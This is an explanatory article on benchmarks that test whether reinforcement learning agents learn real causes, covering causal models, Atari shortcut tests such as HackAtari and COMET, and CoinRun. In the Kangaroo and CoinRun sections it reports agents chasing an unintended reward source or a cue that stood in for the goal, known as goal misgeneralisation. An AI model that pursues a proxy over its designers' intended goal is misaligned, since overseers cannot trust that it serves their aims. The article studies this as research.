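# Benchmarks for causal generalisation in reinforcement learning and for causal discovery in visual world models

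## Causal models, world models and causal generalisation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Researchers use it to train programs that play video games and control robots, and they compare those programs on benchmarks, which are standard tasks with standard scores. The usual score is the reward a program collects, often in the environment where it learned. A program can score well this way by relying on a cue that merely accompanies success, then fail once the cue disappears. Benchmarks for causal generalisation deliberately change the environment to test whether the program's behaviour depends on the real causes of success. Related benchmarks for causal discovery in visual world models test whether a program can work out from images what affects what.

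### Agents and world models

The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each step, the agent observes the environment's *state* (such as the positions of the pieces in a game), takes an *action*, and receives the next state and a number called the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase its reward over time.

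*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the environment with a transition model, p(x′ | x, u), the probability that action u in state x leads to state x′. The agent does not initially know this function. Model-free algorithms improve the policy directly, without learning the transition model. Model-based algorithms learn or are given an approximation of it, which they use to choose actions or to train the policy.

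Such a learned approximation is a *world model*: it predicts the next state from the current state and an action. With a good one, an agent can try out a plan inside the model before spending any time in the real environment. Images complicate this, because a camera or a game screen delivers thousands of pixels and no list of objects. The common remedy is an *encoder*, a neural network that compresses each image o_t into a short list of numbers z_t. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the scheme in two lines:

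z_t = e(o_t)

z_{t+1} ~ p(· | z_t, a_t)

The first line encodes the image, and the second predicts the next code from the current code and the action a_t. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularised the idea in 2018 by training a controller inside a compressed model of its environment. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes a later system in which a world model predicts the outcomes of possible actions, a second network estimates how valuable each outcome is, and a third chooses the action.

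All of this training rewards accurate prediction. It does not force the numbers in z_t to correspond to objects, or the model to predict from causes when a correlate predicts the training data equally well.

### Seeing a value and setting it

Stating that difference exactly takes a *structural causal model*, which describes a system as a list of assignments, one per variable. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write each assignment as

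X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)

Here PA_i stands for the variable's direct causes (its "parents") and U_i for noise (influences from outside the model). Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the *causal graph*. Assignments run only from cause to effect. For example, rain makes people open umbrellas, so open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain.

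An *intervention* sets a variable from outside by replacing its assignment with a constant and leaving every other assignment unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into the variable and keeps the arrows out of it. The intervention is written with the *do-operator* as do(X = x). Softer interventions replace the variable's function with another function instead of fixing a value.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give an example small enough to work by hand. Physicians at a clinic choose between treatments 0 and 1, and each patient either recovers (Y = 1) or does not. The patient's age, U, affects both the choice and the recovery, and is rescaled so that patients are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The physicians give treatment 1 to everyone with U below 0.8 and treatment 0 to the oldest fifth. The example has one adjustable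 parameter. When it is set to 0.2, a patient on treatment 0 recovers if U is below 0.4, and a patient on treatment 1 recovers only if U is below 0.2. Treatment 0 is therefore better, since it cures everyone treatment 1 would cure as well as those with U between 0.2 and 0.4.

Suppose now that an agent has the clinic's records, but with the ages missing. Every patient on treatment 0 has U of at least 0.8, so none of them recovered. Among the patients on treatment 1, those with U below 0.2 recovered, which is 0.2 out of 0.8, or a quarter. The records favour the worse treatment. If the agent instead assigns treatments itself, without regard to age, the ranking turns round:

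| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate on seeing the treatment, P(Y = 1 \| X = x) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Recovery rate on setting the treatment, P(Y = 1 \| do(X = x)) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The records are accurate, but a million more of them would give the same wrong answer, because age is a hidden *confounder* (a common cause of the treatment and the outcome). *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how the two calculations differ. Both average the outcome over the values of the hidden cause, but the first weights each value by how common it is among cases where that action occurred, P(u | x), and the second by how common it is overall, P(u). When the hidden cause does not influence the action, the weights are the same and both calculations give the same answer.

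### Why acting does not guarantee causal knowledge

An agent that chooses its own actions is in the position of an experimenter who assigns treatments. Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* that actions are interventions in the environment, so learning a world model, which predicts what follows an action, is a causal discovery problem. Schölkopf and colleagues likewise consider reinforcement learning closer to causal research than most machine learning is, because an agent that learns from its own current behaviour sometimes estimates do-probabilities directly.

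Being able to act gives an agent an advantage over a program that only observes data. But the agent directly sets only its action. The policy limits how much the rest of the state varies, and a policy that has become repetitive visits few states.

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrates the consequence in a small maze. At the start the agent sees a green or a purple signal, which it can remember, and it must then reach the goal of the same colour. It receives +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. Once the agent has learned the shortest route to each goal, the two routes no longer overlap, and its position reveals which signal it received, so it can forget the signal and steer by position alone without losing reward. Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from one route to the other. Agents trained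 with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns only from its current policy's experience, could no longer pick the correct goal.

Under the learned policy, the agent always receives a reward of +1 when it reaches the green goal. If an intervention places the agent there, the reward may be +1 or −1, depending on the signal. The agent's own policy has created the spurious correlation between the green goal and the reward, and Suau and colleagues call this *policy confounding*.

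More varied experience helped. DQN, which also learns from stored experience of earlier policies, coped with the ice when it stored 100,000 experiences but did worse with 10,000. PPO also coped when random actions replaced a fifth of its choices, although random noise was not enough in another maze. These are toy environments, and Suau and colleagues leave open how far the effect extends to realistic ones.

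An agent that learns from recorded data lacks even the advantage of choosing its actions. In imitation learning, the agent learns to copy an expert's recorded behaviour. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving policy whose input shows both the road and a dashboard lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the lamp predicts braking very well because a driver who braked a moment ago is usually still braking. The policy therefore learns to brake when the lamp is on, and on the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian.

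To test this in the video game Pong, de Haan and colleagues printed the previous action on the screen as a small number. The policy that saw this number predicted the expert's moves in held-out recordings better than a policy that didn't, but it scored worse when it played the game. They found the same pattern in earlier driving results by Wang and colleagues, where a policy with access to the car's past positions had lower prediction error (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989) but averaged more collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

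Some researchers do not accept the causal diagnosis and attribute such failures to feedback, in which the copying policy's own mistakes carry it into states that the expert never visited. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions this dispute and treats the problem as unsolved under either explanation, since each known case has needed either its own fix or burdensome further queries to the expert. The distinction hardly matters for benchmark design, because on both accounts a policy can have a low error on held-out recordings and still drive badly.

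The variables in the clinic example were already named, but an agent with a camera is not given such a list, and single pixels are poor candidates for variables. Schölkopf and colleagues describe a robot hand that moves one finger and makes a cube fall. Only the finger and the cube have moved, but many pixels have changed value, and shifting the camera may change them all. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) therefore separates causal discovery, which looks for the graph over variables already observed, from causal representation learning, which also has to find the variables.

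In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) state that the second task is impossible from passive observation alone. They prove that, under mild assumptions, it becomes possible with pairs of samples from before and after random interventions, even without records of which variable each intervention changed. An acting agent collects similar pairs with every step, but how much it can recover depends on which variables its actions affect.

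### What counts as causal generalisation

*Causal generalisation* is continued good performance or prediction after a change that breaks learned correlations, recombines known causes or alters a causal mechanism.

When a change breaks a spurious correlation, the assignments that matter to the task stay the same, and only the circumstances around them differ. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues imagine a self-driving car trained in sunny California, whose policy has come to treat blue sky as a sign that it is safe to accelerate. That sign is missing in cloudy Seattle, but road geometry and vehicle dynamics work as before, so a policy that depended on them instead would still work.

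Recombination also keeps the assignments unchanged, but gives them combinations of input values that never occurred together in training. For example, an agent may have pushed heavy blocks only on smooth floors and light blocks only on rough ones, and then meet a heavy block on a rough floor. An agent that has learned the effects of weight and friction separately can combine them, whereas one that has learned only what happened in each pairing has no basis for predicting what will happen.

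An altered mechanism is a harder case, because one of the functions f_i has changed and the agent's old knowledge of it is wrong. Schölkopf and colleagues' sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few mechanisms. If so, causal knowledge should still help, because an agent that represents each mechanism separately has to relearn only the few that changed. But if gravity doubles and the agent can't see any sign of it, causal knowledge of the old environment will not produce the right first move. Failure in zero-shot transfer, where the agent gets no further training in the changed environment, is therefore weak evidence of causal ignorance unless the change was visible or the agent had a chance to explore.

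Ordinary generalisation is less demanding than any of this. A new batch of recordings by the same expert, or a new episode of the same game, comes from the same distribution as the training data, so every spurious correlation holds there too. Held-out recordings therefore could not reveal that the Pong policy relied on one.

Tolerance of visual noise is also separate from causal generalisation. Blur, a dimmer picture or a slightly moved camera changes the pixels but not the objects or their effects on one another. A policy may therefore fail under blur because its encoder is fragile, even if its causal knowledge is good.

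Visual noise is not always easy to distinguish from a broken correlation, as a robot experiment in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) illustrates. Simulated two-armed robots learned tasks from demonstrations in which six irrelevant cubes always had the same colours and positions. At test time the cubes varied. A policy could do worse because the changed cubes act as visual clutter, or because it had learned to use the fixed cubes as landmarks for locating its target, although the task does not depend on them. Both faults would lower the success rate. Separating them would take a further comparison, for instance with irrelevant objects of similar size that were absent from the demonstrations and so could not have served as landmarks.

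### What a benchmark can score

A benchmark can measure four things, and they bear on causal knowledge in different ways.

Task reward is the easiest measure to collect and the least direct. In the maze, a policy earned full reward during training while ignoring the signal on which the right answer depended. Reward is much more informative after a suitable change to the environment, but a low score is still ambiguous, because an agent with an accurate world model can plan badly.

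Checking predicted states tests a world model more directly. Ideally, Ke and colleagues would check the model's predictions for every possible intervention in every state, but even small environments have too many cases. They instead sample new episodes with random actions and compare the predicted next state with the true one, partly by how highly the true state ranks among other candidates. Because the actions are random, the agent's own policy does not restrict the test to a narrow range of states. These episodes still come from the training environment, so Ke and colleagues also test the model in environments with a somewhat different causal graph.

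Researchers in causal discovery commonly evaluate a learned graph by counting the arrows on which it differs from the true one. This requires knowing the true graph, and it can't be applied to the many deep reinforcement learning systems that contain no explicit graph. Even a correct graph doesn't always determine the best action. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that if treatment 1 raised the age limit for recovery instead of lowering it, the clinic's graph would be the same but the best treatment would be the opposite one.

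Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in the same situation if one variable had been different. Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish asking whether braking hard will avoid an accident from asking whether hard braking prevented one. The second question takes more information to answer, as the clinic example shows. Suppose a patient received treatment 1 and did not recover, and we want to know whether treatment 0 would have worked. The failure of treatment 1 implies that the missing age, U, is between 0.2 and 0.8. Patients in that range would have recovered on treatment 0 only if U was below 0.4, so the chance that this patient would have recovered is one third. For a patient about whom nothing is known, the chance of recovery under treatment 0 is 0.4.

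Getting from one number to the other requires inferring the hidden conditions from what happened, changing the treatment, and running the assignments again with those conditions held fixed. Schölkopf and colleagues explain that a causal graph with probabilities attached is not enough for this, because different functions and noise terms can produce the same probabilities. The answers are also hard to check outside a simulator, since nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.

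## Atari: what testing in the training game leaves hidden

The Arcade Learning Environment lets reinforcement learning agents play games made for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. The agent sees the screen, chooses joystick moves and earns the game's points. Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced the environment in 2013, and it became the field's most popular benchmark. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reproduces a count in which researchers used it more than the next eight benchmarks combined.

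A good score is about 20 in one game and many thousands in another, so researchers usually report a human-normalised score:

(A − R) / |H − R|

Here A is the agent's average score, R is the score of random play and H is a human's score. A value of 1 means the agent matches the human. In 2020, Agent57 passed the human level in all 57 games of the standard set. Researchers typically measure A in the same game the agent trained on.

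### Why a high score reveals so little

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, argue that testing an agent in the game it trained on masks its reliance on spurious correlations, because those correlations also hold in the test. The usual protocol adds some randomness. Each game starts with up to 30 idle moves, and a quarter of the time the emulator repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This stops an agent from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, but it doesn't remove the spurious correlations.

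The causal structure of each game is fixed too. Opponents follow the same rules in every episode, and no test changes one rule while keeping the others. Some games have harder settings, and earlier researchers found that DQN agents did badly on them, but an agent may do worse there simply because the game is harder.

Atari also has no true causal graph against which to score an agent's knowledge. The games' source code is proprietary, and the benchmark supplies only the screen and the score, whereas designers of environments with adjustable graphs choose the graph. Evaluators must therefore rely on the total score, which two agents can match for different reasons.

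Meta-World and RLBench, which contain 50 and 100 simulated tasks for a robot arm, share several of these limits. Both use the robot's success rate as their main score, which doesn't show whether the robot learned what causes success or relied on a cue that happens to correlate with it. Neither provides a causal graph for scoring, and the physics stays the same across tasks. They vary the test more than Atari does, since objects change position between episodes and some Meta-World evaluations use tasks that were absent from training. However, a new task requires a new skill, so a robot that fails at it may still have had good causal knowledge of the old tasks. Procedurally generated game levels also vary the test, but the same cue can be present in every level.

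### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles bat a ball back and forth, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. The agent controls one paddle, and the game controls the opponent's, moving it towards the height of the ball. The agent's score is its points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6% between them.

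An agent can therefore read the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. This may even be more reliable than looking at the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen. But in the causal graph the arrow runs from the ball to the paddle. Moving the paddle by hand while the ball is flying away from it would not change the ball's path.

Delfosse and colleagues noticed the shortcut because they had built agents whose decisions they could read. These agents take a list of the objects on the screen, compute relations such as the vertical distance between two objects, and use those relations to choose a move. After training, the researchers convert the part that chooses the move into a decision tree. The tree for Pong showed that the agent chose moves based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

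To check this, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The readable agents and ordinary deep networks both fell to the level of random play. The researchers then trained an agent whose object list left out the opponent, and it could play both versions. In ordinary Pong this agent scored 17.5 and the one that used the shortcut scored 17.2, so the standard benchmark could not have shown which agent used the shortcut.

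Researchers had previously examined Pong agents with *importance maps*, which highlight the parts of the image that most affect the chosen move. The maps for the deep networks highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But a map shows which pixels matter, not how the network uses them. The map for a good player that watches the ball to return it and the opponent to aim past it would look much the same as the map for an agent that uses the opponent to locate the ball.

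### Editing the game's memory

Blüml and colleagues built HackAtari to make such tests routine. They did not have the games' source code, so the tool changes values in the emulated console's memory while a game runs. It offers more than 224 variations on more than 33 games. To avoid the problem with harder settings, most variations are meant to keep the game as easy as before or make it easier. If a change would not trouble a human, difficulty is a less likely explanation for an agent's failure.

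The Pong variation, LazyEnemy, intervenes on a single variable, the opponent's vertical position. The researchers first found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. When this value is positive, the ball is heading for the agent, and the tool overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. The opponent therefore stands still until the agent has returned the ball, and then plays normally.

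These are the scores of the six agents that learned from pixels. Each is an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results), with its 95% interval in brackets. Random play scores about −21 in both versions.

| Agent | Original Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 [17, 19] | −15 [−17, −12] |
| C51 | 5 [4, 6] | −13 [−15, −8] |
| PPO | 18 [14, 19] | −15 [−17, −13] |
| i-DQN | 19 [19, 20] | −18 [−19, −17] |
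| MDQN | 20 [18, 20] | −16 [−18, −12] |
| IMPALA | 9 [7, 11] | 6 [1, 10] |

Scores collapsed for five of the six agents. IMPALA's barely changed, although its training game contained the same correlation. IMPALA also had the second-lowest score in ordinary Pong, so it ranks below four agents on the standard benchmark that depended on a shortcut it hardly needed.

Removing the background from the input image also helped. A PPO agent given this input scored 18 [18, 19] in the original game and 12 [10, 15] against the lazy opponent, even though it could still see the opponent's paddle. Evidently, an agent can avoid the shortcut even when the correlation makes it available.

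### Seventeen games

The study's main comparison covers 17 games for which trained agents were publicly available. The main text reports 30 variations, but a figure caption reports 32, which matches the list in the appendix. The pixel agents are the six in the table, although C51 was available for only 12 of the games. The object-based agents all learned with PPO, either from simplified images showing where the objects are or from lists of objects and their properties. No agent trained on the variations. Each agent played 30 episodes of every version, ten for each of three random seeds.

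None of these agents has a learned world model. Blüml and colleagues mention Dreamer, a family of world-model agents that includes the system in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, but did not test it. Their results therefore concern what policies depend on, and leave open whether an agent that plans with a learned model would do better.

Every agent did worse on average across the variations. The readable agents from the Pong work lost the least performance, about 20% overall. IMPALA's average stayed above that of expert humans. The averages hide large differences, as a few of the games show. The human scores come from a separate study of beginners.

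| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | Human beginners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 [97, 99] → −1 [−2, 0] | 94 [92, 97] → −3 [−8, 0] | −3 [−5, 0] → −1 [−7, 6] |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 [30, 31] → 8 [0, 20] | 33 [33, 33] → 35 [29, 38] | 18 [12, 22] → 36 [32, 39] |
| Kangaroo, dangers removed | 13,525 [12,275, 14,243] → 0 [0, 0] | 6,244 [4,200, 8,181] → 0 [0, 0] | 460 [200, 791] → 2,431 [1,616, 3,414] |
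| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 [6,684, 7,600] → 357 [291, 438] | 3,652 [3,089, 4,212] → 631 [527, 744] | 997 [518, 1,492] → 674 [305, 1,206] |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 [1,179, 1,668] → 1,158 [919, 1,385] | 11,514 [5,439, 19,878] → 8,252 [4,306, 13,849] | 238 [148, 338] → 287 [175, 436] |
| Asterix, player becomes Obelix | 8,588 [6,915, 11,412] → 5,594 [4,687, 6,750] | 3,543 [2,084, 7,491] → 240,218 [136,250, 346,501] | 1,358 [458, 2,462] → 20,384 [4,624, 39,712] |

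The most striking case is Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road. Crossing is trivial when every car is stationary, yet DQN, C51 and i-DQN all scored 0, perhaps because they had learned to wait for cars to pass. IMPALA crossed easily, but in another variation, labelled as stopping the cars at the edge, it scored only 11 [6, 19] while PPO scored 39 [37, 39]. One variation per game is therefore too few to rank agents.

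In Space Invaders the intervals before and after the change overlap, so those two drops may be noise. The Asterix scores can't be compared directly, because the change makes points easier to get and raises even random play from about 219 to 2,063. For this reason the study's measure of change first subtracts the random score from each result:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M is the agent's score and R is the random score in the original game, and M′ and R′ are the corresponding scores in the variation.

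### From a lower score to a missing cause

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts, but a drop in performance has at least two other possible explanations. The change may have made the game harder after all, or it may have produced inputs so unlike the training data that the network performed poorly regardless of what it had learned.

The human study examined the difficulty of the variations, using 15 of the games with one variation each. Of the 160 people who completed it, the analysis kept 128 (one passage gives 134). Each person practised a single game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the variation for 15 minutes each, in that order. Human scores were higher on the variation than on the original in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars, and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust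 of the pixel agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

This is decent evidence that most of the changes did not make the games harder. It is weaker evidence about the size of the gap between people and agents, because the researchers picked variations on which most agents had done worse and on which they expected people to cope. Everyone also played the changed version last, after more practice. A sample instruction page for Freeway tells the player that all cars are stopped, a hint that no agent received.

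The beginners' scores also had little room to fall. In Pong they scored −15.2 [−18, −10] in the original game and −12.2 [−17, −6] against the lazy opponent. By the study's measure that is a gain of 55%, but it is only three points and the intervals overlap. PPO's fall from 18 to −15 is a loss of 85%, and it left PPO with about the same score as the beginners had in the original game.

The object-based agents help show which failures come from unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers recoloured River Raid, PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 368, while the agent that saw the image without its background went from 7,948 to 7,638. PPO's failure there seems to be visual, with no bearing on what it had learned about causes. The same is probably true of the red boxer. But when a variation changed how the game works, the object-based agents usually failed too. The agent that saw no background scored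 33 in ordinary Freeway and 0 with the cars stopped, a drop that unfamiliar colours cannot explain.

A list of object positions can also be unfamiliar. In training, the opponent in Pong followed the ball, so an agent rarely or never saw a paddle stand still while the ball moved up or down. A network might respond erratically to that combination even if it had mostly been following the ball. Two other results settle whether the agent relied on the opponent's paddle in Pong. The decision tree used the distance between the paddles, and the agent played well once it could not see the opponent. There is no such evidence for most of the other games.

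Agents fail in Kangaroo for a different reason. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to her captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learn to do that instead. Without the monkeys, the agents score nothing. Punching monkeys does cause reward in the original game, so the agents had learned a true causal relation but pursued a goal that the designers did not intend.

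A drop in performance after a well-chosen change shows that the policy depends on whatever the researchers altered. They need further tests to tell whether the agent had mistaken a correlate for a cause, had never learned an alternative, or could not interpret the image.

### Demonstrations with part of the screen hidden

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses Atari to study a different causal problem, the hidden confounder from the clinic example. A learner watches a skilled demonstrator play, but part of the learner's screen is masked. What the mask hides is the confounder, as the patients' ages were in the clinic.

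In their version of Pong, the mask covers the opponent and the scoreboard. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. The learner cannot see the opponent, so it overestimates how good centre shots are.

Li and colleagues' method, Causal-DQN, assumes the worst about whatever the demonstrations can't reveal. For each state s and action x it learns a lower bound on the best total reward that can follow:

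Q(s, x) = P(x | s) · [average reward + γ · average value of the next state] + P(not x | s) · [a + γ · value of the worst next state]

P(x | s) is how often the demonstrator chose x in state s, a is the lowest possible reward, and γ discounts later rewards. When the demonstrator chose x, the method learns from what happened. When the demonstrator chose something else, it assumes that x would have brought the lowest reward and led to the worst state.

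In the clinic example, there is only one decision, so γ drops out, and the lowest reward is 0. The lower bound is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 for treatment 1 and 0.2 × 0 = 0 for treatment 0. The true recovery rates are 0.2 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 0. Both bounds are correct, but a doctor who picked the treatment with the higher bound would choose the worse one, because the method guarantees only a minimum result for each treatment.

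Causal-DQN did much better than three ordinary DQN learners when Li and colleagues masked twelve games and trained each learner for a million steps. In Pong, Causal-DQN scored 21.0 and the demonstrator 20.8, while the ordinary learners scored between −20.8 and −20.4. On a scale where random play is 0 and the demonstrator is 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 across the twelve games, and the best of the others averaged 0.13.

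It is less clear how much of this comes from handling the confounding. One of the weak learners learned by playing the masked games itself, without demonstrations, so confounded data cannot explain its failure, and it began to improve after about three million steps. In half of the games, the mask hides little more than the score and the remaining lives. None of the three comparison learners saw the same demonstrations on a full screen, so we can't tell how much the mask alone reduced their performance. The method also needs demonstrations of useful play in the visible area. In Boxing, the method scored −16.9 with a stronger demonstrator that fought in the masked half of the ring.

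The masks are based partly on maps of which pixels affected the demonstrator's play, the same kind of evidence that misled people about Pong. Li and colleagues test every learner in the masked game it learned, with the rules unchanged, so their scores measure learning from biased records. A policy that had never seen the opponent's paddle ought to cope with LazyEnemy, but they did not test this.

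### Recovering the rules from memory

*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) addresses the missing causal graph with COMET, a tool that tries to recover a game's actual rules from the console's memory. COMET records the screen, the memory and the player's actions, and finds the objects in each frame. It then uses *symbolic regression*, a search for short formulas that fit the data, to link each object's properties to memory cells. For example, it might find that the ball's height is the value of a certain cell minus 14.

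COMET then searches for the rule that updates that cell at each step. If the rule adds the value of a second cell, COMET looks for that cell's rule too, and continues until every relevant cell has a rule. Finally, a language model labels the cells in words, for example identifying the second one as the ball's vertical speed. The result is a world model whose causal graph a person can read.

Dillies and colleagues tested COMET on one human-played episode each of Pong and Freeway, about 8,000 steps. They compared the memory cells it found with published labels and edited other cells to see whether the picture changed as expected. COMET found the cells that store the objects' positions in both games and the ball's speed in Pong.

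COMET also made a mistake in Pong that closely resembles the agents' shortcut. The opponent follows the ball, so the two usually move at the same vertical speed, and COMET's rule had the ball's speed cell driving the opponent's paddle. The real rule, which compares the heights of ball and paddle, is more complicated, and the regression is biased towards simple formulas. In Freeway, COMET's rule for a car's movement included a cell that always holds −1 during play. The cell only indicates whether the game is over, and editing it left the car's speed unchanged.

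COMET had access to every byte of the game's memory, far more than any agent gets from the screen, but it still reported a correlation as a rule because it only observed the game. Changing the ball's speed and watching the paddle would expose the error. The researchers made such edits by hand and plan to build them into the tool. They have not yet trained an agent on the extracted models, so whether the models help an agent play better is untested.

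## CoinRun: breaking a cue that predicted reward in training

In the Atari tests, researchers took agents that already played well and looked for a change that would expose a shortcut. In a different design, researchers set up the shortcut before training. They choose a cue that predicts reward in every training episode, then separate the cue from the reward at test time to see which one the agent pursues. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game.

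### A hundred thousand levels with the coin in one place

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels. Karl Cobbe and colleagues built it because agents that see only a few levels tend to memorise them. In CoinRun the character starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, by touching a coin, which also ends the episode. An agent that does well on levels it has never seen must have learned to run, jump and dodge.

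CoinRun's generator varies the layout and look of each level, but it always puts the coin at the far right, next to a wall. "Reach the coin" and "go right" therefore earn the same reward in every level, and generating more levels would not distinguish them. To tell the two rules apart, someone has to override the generator and put the coin somewhere else.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, then tested them without further training on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as if the reward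 came from something else.

They measured this separately from incompetence. In the levels with a moved coin, they counted how often an agent missed the coin and still reached the end. In the training levels, they counted how often it died or got stuck before reaching the coin or the end. An agent running right will hit some coins by accident, so they also calculated a baseline for an agent that cannot see the coin. Agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline, so seeing the coin apparently had some effect on them.

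Goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and more randomisation reduced it further.

The agents could have learned either "go right" or "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test which it was. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. PPO also trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate how much reward will follow from each state. The critic's estimates were highest just to the left of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had learned different wrong cues, so inspecting only the critic would have led to a wrong description of what the agent does.

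In another experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice was wrong, because nothing in training settled whether colour or shape mattered. The result therefore reveals a bias of the learner, but can't show whether it had mistaken a correlate for a cause.

### What later experiments added

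In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues replicated the CoinRun result and found another simple remedy. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it. Evidently the training levels need not cover every coin position, as long as they break the correlation between the coin and the end of the level.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels, and their standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved right, jumping or ducking at random, got the coin in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and holes, so the raw success rate is a poor guide to whether it was seeking the coin.

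Armstrong and colleagues report 71.70% for their own method, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. This is not zero-shot transfer, because the agent first explored 50 of the changed levels without reward, a human chose the correct goal from two candidates, and the agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on changed levels.

The 2% figure has not held as a general rule either. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three grid mazes and varied the share of training levels that separate the true goal from the false one, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In one maze, a share of 1% was enough to stop agents pursuing the false goal. In the other two, it took about 10%.

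An agent may learn nothing from rare exceptions because failing on them barely lowers its average reward. Suppose rewards are scaled so that each level gives between 0 and 1. A policy that is perfect in ordinary levels but fails completely in the 1% of levels that distinguish the goals loses at most 0.01 of average reward. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops when the average reward is within 0.01 of the optimum, it can end with this policy.

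Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to correct this by training on levels with high *regret*, which is the best possible reward in a level minus the reward the agent got. An agent that pursues the wrong goal has high regret in the rare levels where the two goals lead to different places, so it trains on those levels more often. Their strongest version prevented goal misgeneralisation at every non-zero share of such levels they tested, but it relied on a program that solves each maze to find the best possible reward. When the same method had to estimate that reward from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests. If no training level separates the goals, the method has none to repeat unless it can create some by editing existing levels.

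An agent's score when the coin is moved therefore depends as much on its training levels as on its learning algorithm. Two agents can be compared fairly only if the cue failed to predict reward in the same share of their training levels.

### Finding out which inputs matter

In imitation learning, the misleading cue may result from the behaviour the policy has to copy. The driving policy whose input included the brake lamp and the Pong policy whose input showed its previous action on the screen both did worse because of the extra information. De Haan and colleagues found that a much larger set of recordings made up for this in some tasks but not in others, and they proposed solving the problem by intervention.

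Suppose that a state consists of n variables. Each of them either influences the expert's action or does not, which gives 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. Training a policy for each is out of the question, so de Haan and colleagues train one network and blank out a random selection of its inputs each time:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

X is the list of state variables and G is a list of n zeros and ones. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a zero in G erases the corresponding input. The network also receives G, so it can identify the erased inputs. After training, any choice of G gives a policy that uses only the selected inputs.

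The researchers can't tell from recordings alone which G is right, because the misleading inputs predict the expert's actions very well. They therefore choose a G, play an episode with that policy and record its total reward. They then use a linear regression to estimate how much each input helps or hurts, and favour the promising choices of G in later episodes. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion possible graphs, but the regression estimates only one weight per input and a constant. If an expert is available, the researchers can instead collect the states on which the differently masked policies disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there.

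In two simple control tasks, driving a car up a hill and making a simulated leg hop, the method needed tens of episodes to close most of the gap to a policy trained without the misleading input. De Haan and colleagues confirmed that it had selected the true causes in both tasks. When it queried the expert, the method also needed far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method that would have needed tens of thousands for the hopping leg.

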